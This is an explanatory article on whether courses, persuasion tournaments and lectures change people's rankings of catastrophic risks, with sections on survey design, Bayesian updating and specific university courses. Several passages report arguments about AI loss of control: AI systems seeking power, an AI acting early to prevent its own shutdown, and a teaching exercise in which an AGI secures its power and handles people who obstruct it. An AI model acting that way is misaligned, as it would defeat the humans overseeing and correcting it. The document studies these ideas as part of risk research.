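# How courses, debates and forecasting exercises change people's rankings of catastrophic risks

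## What does it mean to rank catastrophic risks?

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large share of humanity. Researchers who compare such dangers usually consider five: artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, engineered pandemics, natural pandemics and climate change. Money and attention are limited, so governments, charities and students choosing a career have to rank these risks, and people who know much the same facts often rank them differently. Teachers and researchers have tried to find out whether people's rankings change when they take a course on the subject, hear an expert speak, or spend months arguing with someone who disagrees.

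The astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught one such course at the University of Chicago in the winter of 2024, with a different guest each week. Their syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), opens with Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, on nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had resigned from Google, spoke a week later on machines that outthink people. David Archer spoke on climate change, Carl Bergstrom on misinformation and Asha George on pandemics. In Rivka Galchen's *New Yorker* article about the course, Hinton answers a student's question about safeguards on AI with "My advice is to be seventy-six." Galchen describes him as cheerful and apparently certain that everything would soon go terribly wrong.

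The teachers offered no official ranking. When the course first ran, in 2021, Holz told Newswise that he and Evans had not come in with an agenda. But their sense of which threats were prominent changed over time. In *UChicago Magazine*'s *Are we doomed?*, Holz listed nuclear war, climate change and disinformation as the "headline threats" of the 2021 class, with AI still "waiting in the wings". By 2024, the course devoted its second week to AI.

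After the 2024 course, an interviewer for the University of Chicago asked which doomsday scenario was the scariest. Audrey Scott, a fourth-year student, chose nuclear war as the "most pressing" because almost every other threat seemed to lead back to it. Holz said that a full nuclear war would be beyond awful, that climate change was already happening, and that the fear of the day was disinformation, since it weakens society's ability to deal with everything else. Their answers to this one question drew on several criteria: how bad the event would be, how soon it might come, and which problem people need to fix before they can fix the others.

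### Where the lines fall

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. When the podcast host Liron Shapira asked Holz in early 2026 for his probability of doom, Holz took doom to mean the end of civilisation, perhaps with survivors but without electricity or working governments. He said the probability was most likely 30 to 50% over roughly a century.

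The choice of line can reverse a ranking. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, published the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts:

| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

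On these numbers, nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI is about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. The order of the two kinds of pandemic also reverses, though the catastrophe figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The nuclear pattern is easy to explain. The astrophysicist Robert Rosner told *UChicago Magazine* that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. But people live from Antarctica to the high Himalayas, and the palaeontologist David Jablonski argued in the same magazine that such a widespread species is hard to kill off entirely.

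Climate change has no row in the table, and it fits the format badly. Holz conceded to Shapira that climate change by itself, over the coming decades, would not be as catastrophic as a full nuclear war. He calls it a threat multiplier because it creates refugees and conflicts over water and farmland, which make war more likely. He raised a similar puzzle about whether an AI system inside a nuclear command launching the missiles would be a nuclear catastrophe or an AI catastrophe. Two people with identical beliefs could classify it differently and so rank the risks differently.

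### The short case for AI

The danger from AI takes more explaining than nuclear war or a plague, which most readers can picture. It has two main routes, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists under malicious use and malfunctions. In the first, people use AI to do harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an expert consensus that better AI performance at tasks such as pathogen design lowers the expertise a person needs to misuse biology. The second is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument for this second risk into steps, and Hadshar reports his probability for each step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith gives a 65%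 chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities, and an 80% chance that there are strong incentives to build and use them. He gives a 40% chance that systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that merely look safe enough to deploy, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems then seek power on a scale that does more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplied together, these give about a 14% chance that all four happen.

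Critics dispute each step. Tournament participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, that an AI system would gain little from hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would fight back or keep AI away from critical systems. Those who gave high estimates replied that such a system might act early to prevent its own shutdown, that handing it control would be too efficient to resist, and that it might need to succeed only once. The *Singapore Consensus* judged in August 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause a full loss of control, though evidence of the abilities this would require was growing and systems already used them in some scenarios.

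### Probability, rating and rank

A researcher can ask about all this in three ways, and the answers do not convert into one another.

One way to find out how people rank risks is to ask for a probability. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reported that when it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was around 15%. Another way is to ask for a rating, such as how important each danger is on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings are easy to give, but a worried person can give every danger a 5.

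Ranking risks requires people to put one above another. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey that asked people to list three possible causes of human extinction within a century, from most to least probable. Pollsters often ask respondents only to pick causes, without ordering them. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and about 17% AI. When Rethink Priorities, in *AI surveys*, allowed only one choice, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. That 4% share is compatible with a median probability of 15% for AI, because someone who gives AI 15% and nuclear war 20% will pick nuclear war.

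All of those questions order dangers by likelihood. A priority ranking orders them by how much attention or money each should get, and that requires more than a probability. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put AI and pandemics at the top of its own list while a poll of the public put other threats higher. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), it explained that the list also favours problems that get less attention than they warrant. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this into arithmetic with three factors:

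- scale: how much better the world would be if people solved the problem;
- solvability, often called tractability: the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve;
- neglectedness: how little money or labour already goes to it.

The value of an extra dollar is then roughly the scale times the solvability, divided by current spending.

The table illustrates this with a hypothetical student. She thinks that three catastrophes would be equally bad, that the world spends $2 billion a year on preventing each one, and that doubling any of these budgets would cut the risk of that catastrophe by a tenth. Each cell gives her probability for a catastrophe, followed by the number of percentage points by which she thinks an extra $100 million would reduce it.

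| Danger | Before the course | After lectures on the dangers | After a lesson on budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4%; 0.02 | 8%; 0.04 | 8%; 0.04 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2%; 0.01 | 4%; 0.02 | 4%; 0.02 |
| AI | 1%; 0.005 | 2%; 0.01 | 2%; 0.10 |

The lectures double all her probabilities but leave her ranking unchanged. Then she learns that spending on AI safety is $200 million, a tenth of what she had supposed. Her probabilities stay the same, but AI moves from last place to first. Her beliefs about tractability can also change her ranking. If she had instead kept her old belief about the AI budget and decided that doubling the nuclear budget would remove only a hundredth of the danger, nuclear war would have dropped from first place to last. A survey that recorded only her probabilities would show a big change after the lectures and none after the lesson on budgets, while a survey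 of her priorities would show the reverse.

Hadshar reports a similar pattern among real forecasters. The tournament's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, and then the time of 100 new researchers. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share each time, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one. Another question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on prevention, so that no danger was more neglected than another. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share on this question. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. That is plausible, but the wording also differed, since the $10,000 was for "X-risk avoidance" (existential risk) and the $50 billion was for avoiding catastrophic risk.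 The superforecasters already thought AI much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

### Who answers, and after what

The group labels in these studies sound more definite than they are. A domain expert is a person chosen for knowledge of a particular risk. For the tournament, two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to a passage that readers quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and it has long worried about AI, so a gap between the two groups may partly reflect their different social circles. The superforecasters earned their title on questions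 that mostly resolve within two years, and their accuracy on forecasts for 2100 is untested.

The students have usually chosen to take an elective with a title like *Are We Doomed?*. More than 75 signed up for one such course in Chicago in 2021. These students are unlikely to be typical of undergraduates, let alone of the public.

Structured exposure, meaning a planned encounter with arguments about risk, also varies widely. The lightest form is a single talk, assigned article, interview or debate that takes an hour or two. A course spreads the material over weeks, with guest lecturers, as in Chicago, or with a facilitator and a reading list. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* describes eight weeks of reading with a 90-minute discussion each week. A persuasion tournament adds prizes for accurate forecasts and for rationales that improve other people's forecasts.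 *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament worked first in separate groups and then in merged ones, and that participants typically put in dozens of hours. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on one between people concerned about AI and sceptics.

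Suppose a student starts the course in Chicago most worried about climate change and finishes it most worried about AI. She may have learned facts or arguments that changed her beliefs. The change may instead be a framing effect, in which her beliefs stayed the same but a different wording, response scale or list of options led her to answer differently. Or the cause may be the order of the sessions and the speaker. She heard about AI from Geoffrey Hinton in the second week, and the same arguments from a duller lecturer in another week might not have changed her ranking. Her answers on the last day would look the same in all three cases, and telling them apart requires a comparison group, varied questions or a different order of sessions.

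## How can one tell learning from other causes of a shift?

Organisers usually test whether a course changed people's minds with a pre/post survey, asking the same people the same questions before and after the course. Suppose the students in a class give an AI catastrophe an average probability of 10% in January and 20% in May. Attributing the ten-point rise to the course assumes that, without it, the students would have given the same answers in May as in January. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality*, an evaluation of a course for doctoral students, states this assumption explicitly.

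### What spoils a before-and-after comparison

Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, list reasons other than the course itself that students' answers might change between its start and end. One is the news. A class that ran from January to May 2023 would have been under way when GPT-4 was released, and Carlsmith wrote that May that people who had not worried about AI often began to worry after trying a new model. Some of the students would have begun to worry without any course.

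Dropout can shift the average even if nobody changes their mind. If 40 students in a class of 100 put the risk at 30% and the other 60 put it at 5%, the average is 15%. If half of the less worried group then lose interest and leave before the second survey, the average rises to just over 19%. Comparing only the people who answered both surveys removes this error, but those who stayed may be the ones who found the material convincing.

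Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Someone who gives an extreme answer, perhaps because she has just watched a frightening film or misplaced a decimal point, will probably give a more ordinary one next time. So if organisers use a single survey to pick the most sceptical people for a workshop, the group's average risk estimate will tend to rise even if the workshop teaches nothing. People in an extreme state also often recover without help. *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before they were treated.

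Self-selection biases the subtraction less, but the ten-point difference then applies only to the kind of people who sign up for courses on catastrophic risks.

A course can also change how students interpret the questions. In January, a student may take "catastrophe" to mean any disaster that leads the news. By May, she knows that the tournament's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, so her estimate may fall even if she now thinks the world is more dangerous. The surveys can affect the results too. Taking the first one may prompt students to think more about the risks, and by the last one they may have stopped answering carefully. *Threats to Validity* gives the hypothetical example of students who sit through a six-hour workshop on alcohol and then rush through 100 questions, answering at random. Their scores would show no benefit from the workshop, even if they had learned something.

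A shift may also reflect demand effects, in which students give the answer they think the surveyor wants. The person who teaches the course often writes the survey too, and after ten weeks most students can guess which answer she would prefer.

### A control group that learns something else

A control group sees the same news, takes the same surveys and regresses to the mean in the same way, so these can't explain a difference between the groups. But if its members get no teaching, they also miss the professor's attention and the weekly discussions, and researchers can't tell whether the subject of the course or the experience of taking one caused the difference. It is therefore better for the control group to take a course on another subject.

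Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating meat is wrong, and the other read one arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each group then discussed its article with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. If the groups started out alike, the 14-point difference is the estimated effect, and no earlier survey is needed.

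To limit demand effects, the researchers told students that their teaching assistants would not see the answers, and they placed the meat questions among others on casual sex, luxury spending and pirated music. They also obtained dining-card receipts, which the students did not know anyone would examine. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. A wish to please the professor is unlikely to explain this drop. A separate test with restaurant vouchers found no difference, though only a third of the students used theirs.

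The study still doesn't show what persuaded the students. The teaching assistants chose their topics, and everyone who taught the meat sessions was a vegetarian. Agreement ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's, and the lower figure is no higher than the control group's. Students who watched an optional video about factory farming agreed more often than those who skipped it, but people who already disliked factory farming may have been keener to watch. In their follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) had half of 730 students watch the video.

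A course on catastrophic risk could borrow the design. A random half of the class would study AI for three weeks while the other half studied pandemics. Everyone would take the survey, and then the halves would swap. If the AI sessions raised estimates for AI alone, the cause would probably be something specific to those sessions. If they also raised estimates for nuclear war, the students might instead have become more anxious, or more willing to write down large numbers.

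Adding groups that skip the first survey would show whether answering it changes later answers. Researchers call the full version Solomon's four-group plan. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* describes a study with this plan in which the control classes had ordinary lessons on stress and the other classes had a specially designed unit.

### How large is the shift?

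Suppose one student raises her estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2%, and another raises his from 20% to 25%. His change is 50 times as large as hers in percentage points, but hers is larger in relative terms, because she doubled her estimate while he raised his by a quarter.

Log-odds capture her side of the comparison. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

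log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Student | Change in probability | Shift in percentage points | Change in log-odds | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | −6.91 to −6.21 | 0.69 |
| Second | 20% to 25% | 5 | −1.39 to −1.10 | 0.29 |

On this scale she has moved more than twice as far as he has. Percentage points are better for measuring what is at stake, since five extra points of risk mean 50 times as many expected deaths as a tenth of a point. Log-odds better measure how much it took to move someone, but they are awkward for very low estimates. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, and a person who carelessly types 0.001% one day and 0.01% the next has shifted by 2.3, far more than either student. A study that reports only one of the two measures can therefore give a very different impression of how much a class changed its views than if it had reported only the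 other.

Neither measure says whether a ranking changed. For that, researchers can use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Five risks make ten pairs. A pair is concordant if the same risk comes first in both rankings, and discordant if the order flips. With no ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Take a student who ranks the risks like this:

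| Place | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climate change | Nuclear war |
| 2 | Nuclear war | AI |
| 3 | Engineered pandemic | Climate change |
| 4 | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
| 5 | AI | Natural pandemic |

AI has overtaken climate change and both kinds of pandemic, and nuclear war has overtaken climate change. That makes four discordant pairs and six concordant ones, so tau is (6 − 4) / 10, or 0.2.

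Tau gives a swap in the last two places the same weight as a swap in the first two, although only the latter would matter to a funder who pays only for work on the top risk. It also has to be calculated for each student separately, because if half of a class moves AI up and the other half moves it down, the class's average ranking may not change at all. Few people would produce exactly the same ranking on two different days, so the right benchmark is the control group's tau, which will usually be somewhat below 1.

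### What a rational student should expect

Log-odds have another use, because evidence adds up on that scale. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person revises a probability, has a simple form in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a lecture contains a fact that is twice as likely to appear in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. A student who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should move to 33% (odds of 2 to 4). A classmate who began at 0.1% should move to 0.2%. Both shift by 0.69 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of 2.

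Students who start with very different estimates, learn the same thing from a lecture and agree on what it is evidence for should shift by similar amounts in log-odds but by very different amounts in percentage points. If they all end up near the number on the lecturer's slide, they have probably copied it. Deferring to someone who knows more may be sensible, but it is different from weighing the argument.

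Bayes' rule also implies that people's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. Suppose a student who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10% is about to hear a lecture. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will contain a strong argument and raise her probability to 30%, and an 80% chance that it won't and will lower her probability to 5%. The average she expects is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. If she expected an average of 15%, she would already have reason to say 15%. The same holds for any evidence, because the chance of each possible message times the probability of catastrophe given that message is the probability of both together, and these add up to the overall probability of catastrophe.

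As Carlsmith explains, she can predict which way her estimate is likely to move, and in this example she is 80% sure that it will fall. But the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero, so a small, likely fall has to be balanced by a large, unlikely rise.

A shift can also be predictably upward. Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Katja Grace, describes someone in a boat who is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead and thinks that any waterfall there has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him. He therefore puts his risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign to that effect after one mile. So he is 80% sure that he will see no sign and become more worried, but his estimate would rise by only two points, to 10%. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is probably coming and probably safe may be in a similar position.

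The chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present size can be at most 1 in x, so a student at 1% should give herself no more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith noticed a related inconsistency in his own thinking. He had published a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Given his 65% probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then, this implied about an 8% risk once such systems existed. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he actually faced them, and decided that 5% was too low.

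### Changing one's mind too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) builds a test on the same theorem. The test does not require knowing the right answer, so it can be used on forecasts about 2100. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

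In their example, someone waits to see whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

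Suppose a student's probability of an AI catastrophe goes from 10% to 40%, 15%, 35% and back to 10% over four guest lectures. Her movement is 0.255, but her uncertainty has not fallen. A Bayesian who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of at most 0.09, even if she follows the question until the answer is known. One such student proves little, since a Bayesian could move at least that much up to 35% of the time. A class of such students would suggest that each speaker had undone the effect of the previous one.

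Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in one half of a year tended to do so in the other half. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If that holds for catastrophic risks, an hour's talk could shift people's views too much and a term of good evidence could shift them too little, so the size of a shift would be a poor guide to how much anyone learned.

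With only two readings per person, the movement test mostly detects drift towards 50%. If a class's estimate rises from 5% to 10%, the class has become less certain, so the change counts as excess movement. Rational people can move this way once, when the evidence surprises them. Having many students in the class does little to rule this out, because they all heard the same lectures and shared the same surprise. The pattern becomes suspicious when the estimate rises in every class, year after year.

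### Why a predictable rise is not proof of error

Even then, the students may be reasoning well, because drift can also come from a bad starting point. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who followed Bayes' rule perfectly but started at 60% instead of the correct 50%. With 100 such sequences of beliefs, a simple test for average drift gave a positive result 52% of the time. The movement test did so only 6% of the time, about the rate expected from false positives alone.

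An outsider who starts with a different estimate can foresee which way a learner will shift on average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that when two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, each expects new evidence to move the other's estimate closer to their own, on average. Suppose a teacher puts the probability of a danger at 50% and a student puts it at 5%. Both are about to see a study that has an 80% chance of a positive result if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. A positive result would raise the student's estimate to about 17%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, these average 5%. The teacher thinks a positive result is more likely than she does, and so expects her estimate to average about 9%. The student expects the teacher's estimate to fall to about 34% on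 average.

Newcomers to a subject often share a gap in their knowledge. If nearly everyone who enrols in a course overestimates how much is spent on AI safety, a teacher who knows the true figure can predict how their priorities will change, but the students cannot, because they do not know their estimates are too high.

That defence weakens once students know that almost everyone leaves the course more worried. A student who knows this has a reason to worry more on the first day, provided she thinks the others became more worried for good reasons. If she doesn't, Carlsmith compares her to someone afraid of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on board but should not raise her estimate beforehand. A reading list that the teacher chose to alarm students would raise estimates every year, whether the danger was large or small, and a student who took it for a fair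 sample could reason correctly and still end up too worried.

A teacher could test whether a shift comes from learning by announcing last year's results before handing out the first survey. If students took those results as evidence, their first answers would be higher than last year's and the later rise would be smaller. If they started just as low and rose just as far, either they did not believe the announcement or something other than new information caused the rise.

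### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what to expect from each cause acting alone, though several may act at once in a real class. Knowledge scores are marks on a quiz about the facts and about the arguments on both sides. In the last column, refusing to change one's mind is not a sign of learning, because a person who has learned the case for a danger should still adjust her view when she meets a good objection she had not considered. The entries on order are the least certain, because the belief-adjustment model, a psychological theory of how people combine successive arguments, predicts effects that depend on how the arguments are presented.

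| Cause of the shift | Knowledge scores | A different wording | A different order or speaker | Months later | After the best counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rise, and those who learn more of what was new to them shift more | Shift remains | Shift remains | Most of it remains, unless people forget or learn something new | People move according to the strength of the objection and can explain why |
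| Framing effect | Need not change | Shift shrinks, vanishes or reverses | Little difference | Returns whenever the old wording does | Little difference while the wording stays the same |
| Order effect | About equal in every order | Shift remains | Shift changes when the order does | Probably fades | Depends heavily on whether they come first or last |
| Speaker effect | About equal for every speaker | Shift remains | Shift changes with the speaker | Probably fades with the memory of the speaker | Depends heavily on who presents them |
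| Demand effect | Need not change | Shift is largest where the wanted answer is obvious | Shift follows what the organisers seem to want | Vanishes when a stranger asks, or when answers are truly anonymous | Answers change only if the organisers seem to want them to |

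## Do courses change what students rank first?

In the spring of 2011, Geoff Anders tried to convince two undergraduate classes that artificial intelligence would soon kill everyone. He spent three sessions with each class on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and surveyed the students before and after (Anders 2011, *AGI threat persuasion study*). As far as he knew, nobody had run such a study before.

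### Three sessions on AI

Anders wanted the students to think of the danger themselves. He asked them to plan how an AGI would pursue the goal of becoming the best possible chess player. In their first plans, it studied the rules and calculated moves. Anders pointed out that a person who did only that would starve, and that a thunderstorm could cut the AGI's power and stop it from playing. When students suggested a backup generator, he asked what would happen if humans didn't want to install one. He kept asking how the AGI would carry out each proposal. The exercise pushes students towards the uncomfortable thought that a machine with a harmless goal still has reasons to secure its power supply and to deal with people who get in its way.

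He also used what he called "non-rational methods of persuasion". He showed a video of BigDog, a walking robot, because many people find it freaky. Then he played two clips from *Terminator 2*. The first shows a future war between humans and robots. In the second, the characters discuss how people built Skynet, the AI that starts the war. Anders chose that clip because it had the most ominous dialogue he could find. Throughout, he tried to hide his own opinion.

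After the three sessions, the students expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact on the world than they had before. The shift was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference of that size, but it could still have been small. The results also concern only AI, so a student could have changed their views on it considerably and still have ranked nuclear war first.

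A reader on the forum LessWrong found a mistake in the paper's data, in a thread called *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*. Three students in the 8:30 class had answered only the second survey, and Anders's table counted their final answers as changes, as if each had started from zero. He corrected the table, but his final conclusions stayed the same because they came from students who had answered both surveys.

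A more basic complaint was that there was no control group. One reader wrote that a competent teacher who believed in a threat and required attendance could raise students' fear of almost anything, and suggested teaching other classes about invading aliens or the biblical End Times. If those students had become just as afraid of aliens, the AI result would have been evidence that teachers can influence students, but very little evidence that AI is worth worrying about. Anders liked the idea of a class on another threat, but he thought that his first survey made an untaught control group unnecessary. That seems wrong, because news may also have changed students' opinions. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, for example, and only a group of students who had no AI sessions could have shown how much such news was changing opinions.

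Readers also accused Anders of bias. He had told the classes beforehand that the AI arguments were "awesome" or "epic", he set no homework in which students could look for counterarguments, and he invited no sceptic. Anders replied that he was testing a method of persuasion, and had never meant to find out how students would respond to an unbiased presentation of the evidence. This is a fair answer to the charge of bias. The study is evidence that a teacher who tries hard to persuade students can change what they report about AI within three sessions. But it doesn't show whether the reasoning or the robots caused the change, because every student got both.

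The argument he taught also had a weak step, which his critics found quickly. The argument was roughly that almost any goals an AGI might have would be catastrophic for humans if it pursued them with overwhelming power. Therefore an AGI with almost any goals would cause a catastrophe, and since people will invent one soon, a catastrophe will come soon. One reader objected that the same reasoning proves that books will be gibberish, since almost any string of letters is gibberish. Engineers don't pick goals at random, just as authors don't pick letters at random. Defenders of the argument answered that programmers usually get a program right by watching it crash and fixing it, and that engineers might not get a second attempt with an AGI. Their opponents expected the first AGIs to be weak, which would give engineers plenty of practice. Students who had worked through this exchange would have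 been better placed to judge the danger, and some might have moved back towards their first answers.

### What later courses measured

Stanford's course *Preventing Human Extinction* looks like a better place to study rankings, because it covers nuclear war, infectious disease, climate change and malicious uses of AI side by side. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who studies climate change, created it for first-year students. They expected about 40 students in 2019 and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*.

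Luby and Edwards spend much of the course on why people judge such dangers badly. One reason is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to what comes easily to mind. They assign fiction as well as research papers because few people can picture a nuclear winter from a journal article. A good story may correct the bias, as Luby hopes, but it could also create a new one if students read a gripping story about one danger and a dry paper about another.

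The 2020 class was studying pandemics when COVID-19 arrived. Brooke Swain, a student, said that the class could move on to policy without spending much time proving that the threat existed. Even with careful surveys before and after the course, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the lectures from that of the pandemic. The published evidence of how the course affected students is anecdotal. Vinjai Vale said that it had led to his interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI, and Rashid Al-Abri, who was stuck on campus because of the pandemic, said that it had changed how he thought about climate change and nuclear catastrophe. These accounts come from a university news story about the course, which was unlikely to feature students who got little out of it.

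Harvard has published far more about CS 2881, a graduate-level course on AI safety that the computer scientist Boaz Barak first taught in the autumn of 2025. The head teaching assistant describes it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. The staff received 274 expressions of interest and admitted about 70 students, based partly on a homework assignment in which applicants reproduced a published result about AI misbehaviour, so everyone admitted had already done some AI safety research. Researchers from leading AI companies gave many of the lectures.

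In its official evaluation, Harvard (2025) asked whether the course had changed students' views on AI safety, including its importance and the chance that things would end well. Of 65 students, 44 filled in at least part of the form, and about a dozen answered this question. Only one clearly put AI first among all problems, writing that they now considered AI safety "the world's most important problem" and wanted to work on it. Another took some misalignment risks more seriously, but still expected near-term harm to come from job losses, scams and cyberattacks. A third had never believed that AI would soon rise up and kill everyone, and felt that the course had confirmed that view.

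Some students may have become less worried. When asked what they took from the course, one wrote that they had learned not to fear the rapid growth of AI and to approach it with cautious optimism.

Of the 69 students, 21 answered the staff's own questionnaire, and the head teaching assistant had ChatGPT summarise their answers. According to the summary, some students felt better informed but had not radically changed their overall stance. That is a good outcome for a course, since people can learn a great deal about a danger without ranking it higher or lower. But a summary of 21 volunteers' comments, with no count of how many said this, is weak evidence of how common it was.

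The Harvard evaluation gives firmer numbers on careers. Of the 32 students who answered, 18 said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so", and only one said it had no effect. The other 33 students in the class did not answer, so the share for the whole class could be anywhere from 28% to 78%, depending on how they would have answered. The direction of the effect is also unknown, because a student who decided against a career in AI safety could give the same answer as one who chose it.

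One student complained that the course treated the industry's safety research "as gospel" and left too little time to challenge the guest speakers. The same student thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. But 27 of 29 respondents felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. Still, any change in students' views is hard to interpret, because students who hear mostly from people who work on a problem may come to rate it highly out of respect for the speakers.

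*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course on AI safety at a science and engineering university in Japan. The 35 students met once a week for three and a half hours, heard lectures and invited talks, and planned in groups how to test an AI system for a particular failure. Nineteen answered an anonymous survey at the end. Sixteen were satisfied overall, and the same number felt they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims on ethics and safety. Two said they had not achieved those aims at all.

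Tan and his co-authors acknowledge that they surveyed students only once, relied on the students' own opinion of how much they had learned, and gave no test before or after. They plan to add such checks. They could easily have included a question about priorities, because their paper reproduces the results of a 2021 survey on what worried Japanese students most about AI, in which 58% chose unemployment and 3% chose malicious AI. Asking the class the same question in the first and last weeks would have shown whether lectures on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed students' answers.

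BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, wants its graduates to do useful work on the problem, so it is more interested in their careers than in their beliefs. Jones (2024) explains in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that this impact is hard to measure and slow to appear, so BlueDot tracked things it could count sooner. Half of the participants completed a project, up from 36% in the previous round, and 67% attended the eighth session. Participants rated the readings highly in every week except the second, which introduced the alignment problem.

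Jones offers only an impression of what participants believed, based on interviews, projects and conversations with the people who led the discussions. Participants had applied for an AI safety course and stayed to the end, and they learned the technical material very well, but they often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, and BlueDot decided to rewrite the second week. This suggests that people can understand a subject without seeing why others consider it a priority, although the judgement is subjective and comes from an organisation that wanted its participants to be more worried than they were.

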